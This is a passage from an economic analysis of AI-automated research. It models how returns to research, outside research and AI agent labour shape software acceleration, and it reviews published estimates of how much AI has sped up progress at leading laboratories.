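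These differences greatly affect how quickly software progress accelerates. Forethought sets λ, the exponent on research done in parallel, at 0.6. With that value and an r_lab of 1.1, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 2% less time than the one before, so the tenth takes 86% as long as the first. With an r_lab of 2.2, each doubling takes 20% less time, and the tenth takes 13% as long as the first. The narrow estimate of 1.3 puts the tenth at 40%, which overstates the acceleration if r_lab is 1.1 and understates it if r_lab is 2.2.

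A laboratory that automates research could probably replace some outside research, but not all of it. Many of the outside methods that laboratories use needed few people and little compute, so a laboratory with enormous amounts of automated labour could surely have found some of them itself. The best argument that outsiders would still matter is that they think differently. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that copies of one model share its biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Trammell expects that developers will eventually make teams of AI researchers more varied than human teams, which would make outside research easier to replace.

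If outside research is even harder to replace than in the multiplying case, it would limit the laboratory's progress however high the field-wide r was.

### Evidence that could separate the two cases

Both cases start from the same r_lab, so data on small changes in a laboratory's staff can't be used to tell them apart. Distinguishing them would require data from a period when inside labour becomes very large compared with outside research, or when outside research suddenly becomes less available.

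Suppose the leading academics and open-model companies stopped publishing and usable outside work fell by 10%. In the multiplying case with an s of 0.5, a laboratory's research input would fall by about 5%, regardless of how much labour it had. In the adding case, a laboratory whose own research was ten times as large as the usable outside work would lose less than 1%. Publication has gradually become rarer since about 2023, while laboratories were buying far more compute.

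An experiment would give cleaner evidence. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large populations of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train. This would show when extra agents begin mostly to repeat each other's work. A laboratory could also let only half of the teams read recent outside papers. The result would favour the multiplying case if the papers helped large teams by as large a percentage as small ones, and the adding case if large teams hardly needed them. The models must not have seen the papers in training, which is difficult to arrange because the best models are usually the newest.

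### If others automate too

So far this section has assumed that only one laboratory automates its research. If its rivals do too, the relevant exponent is the combined exponent for every group whose research labour now grows as software improves.

Suppose a laboratory's own staff have an exponent of 0.5, those at rival laboratories 0.2 and everyone else 0.3. Staff at all the laboratories grow at a log rate of 0.83, and everyone else at 0.18. Total input then grows at 0.635, and the field-wide r is 1.7.

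| Who automates | Combined exponent | Value to compare with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All the laboratories | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1.7 |

In this example, a laboratory can't sustain acceleration by itself, but it can if the rest of the industry automates at the same time. That depends on rivals' software improving at a similar rate and on their findings still reaching the laboratory. If every laboratory kept its automated research secret, rivals' extra labour would do little for this laboratory, and its value would fall back towards 0.9.

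Trammell notes that AI models, unlike human researchers, presumably won't be tempted to leave a laboratory and start a competitor. He suggests this might help technological progress, and some growth models support that idea. But rivals could entirely lose the ability to learn which experiments failed by hiring people who remember them.

Giving outsiders the same AI systems would bring the broad r back, because every kind of research labour would grow with software. Outsiders would probably get the systems late, though. A three-month delay hardly matters while progress is steady, since outside labour still grows at the same rate as the laboratory's. If software improves threefold a year, a model three months old is behind by a factor of 1.3. If progress becomes three times as fast, the factor is 2.3, and outsiders fall further behind for as long as the acceleration continues. A laboratory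 that kept its best models internal would slow its rivals and, in the multiplying case, its own progress as well.

The adding case depends less on whether research is also automated elsewhere. Automation elsewhere raises total research input sooner, but the broad r applies even without it if the laboratory has enough automated labour of its own.

### AI agents as research input

AI systems already write most of the code at leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. A research input series that counts only employees omits this work, so it understates how fast input has grown and overstates r.

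The error has a particular form, because the missing labour depends on the software whose progress the estimator is trying to explain. Suppose effective labour is the number of staff multiplied by A^f, where f measures how much better software adds to each person's work. In a steady state,

g_A = r (g_staff + f g_A)

and dividing software growth by staff growth gives

g_A / g_staff = r / (1 − f r)

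If the true r is 1.3 and f is 0.25, estimating r from the headcount gives 1.9. This inflated estimate already includes part of the feedback from AI to research, so a forecaster who used it in a model of automated research would count that part twice.

It is hard to measure how much labour the AI systems supply, and counting agents would be a poor method because many may do the same work. Trammell proposes that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the labour or the technology for dividing it up, coordinating it and combining the results. If that technology improves more slowly than the supply of agents grows, progress accelerates less than the standard model predicts, and the acceleration may not continue indefinitely.

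Forethought separates the number of AI researchers from their speed. In its main scenario, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and each thinks 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. But with λ at 0.6 and labour supplying half of research input, the extra copies speed up progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking 5.5-fold, for a total speedup of about 15-fold. If outsiders who hadn't automated supplied half of the research labour, and the two groups' contributions multiplied rather than added, the total speedup would be only about fourfold.

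Another option is to measure how much faster people work with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) uses "coding uplift", the speedup that AI gives software engineers at the leading companies. This isn't the same as a speedup in research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who says that some of his colleagues disagree with him, considers the case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time on such work, even infinitely fast coding could only double their output, and coding 12 times as fast would make them 1.8 times as productive.

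Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, instead infers the increase in research labour from the rate of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute growth didn't speed up, software progress must have sped up by more than that. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Software research in turn depends on both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour rose roughly tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the increase at about twelvefold.

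A tenfold rise makes headcount almost useless as a measure of input. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the whole rise happened in one year, while staff grew 2.3-fold and software progressed 2.5 times as fast as its old rate of threefold a year. Dividing software growth by staff growth gives an r of 3.3, and dividing it by the growth of all labour, human and AI, gives 0.9. Both are wrong because input has jumped and the field is nowhere near a steady state. The definition of r requires dividing by the growth of cumulative research, which gives about 1.4, assuming that λ is 1.

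Cotra's figures also allow a crude test of the two cases, because the calculation ignores outside research. If outsiders supplied half of the research in the multiplying sense and hadn't sped up, Anthropic's labour would have needed to rise 16-fold to 81-fold to make its software progress two to three times as fast. In the adding case, starting from equal shares, it would have needed to rise only 7-fold to 17-fold. The staff's twelvefold figure fits the adding case and is too low for the multiplying case. This is only weak evidence for the adding case, or for a small outside share, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them and outsiders have AI systems too.

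An estimator who adds AI labour to a series that already includes compute has to avoid counting the same chips twice, because agents run on the laboratory's computers. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents also control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. Chips that run agents belong in the labour input, and chips that run experiments belong in experiment compute.

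### How much AI has sped up progress

Laboratories and outside analysts disagree about whether AI has sped up progress much. The largest estimate with detailed evidence is METR's, which is that Anthropic has improved its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. So the 1.4 isn't an estimate of how much the whole field has accelerated.

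METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that the estimate implies a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. All of them now expect an AI system in 2027 that could replace a company's whole research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. They cite METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change, so their forecast isn't independent evidence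 that the speedup happened.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It found that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved.

In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their quick release. Google had released four of them in five weeks, but four variants of one generation are better evidence of the pace of launches than of the pace of research. Kavukcuoglu also didn't claim that the process ran without people.

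His remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report, because research input has to keep growing to hold software progress steady. Suppose steady threefold progress requires labour to grow 2.3-fold a year, but a laboratory's staff grow only 1.5-fold. AI systems that increase the work each person does by about 1.5-fold a year would make up the difference. Progress wouldn't accelerate, but it would have slowed without AI. An estimator who counted only the staff would get an r of 2.7, when the true value was 1.3.
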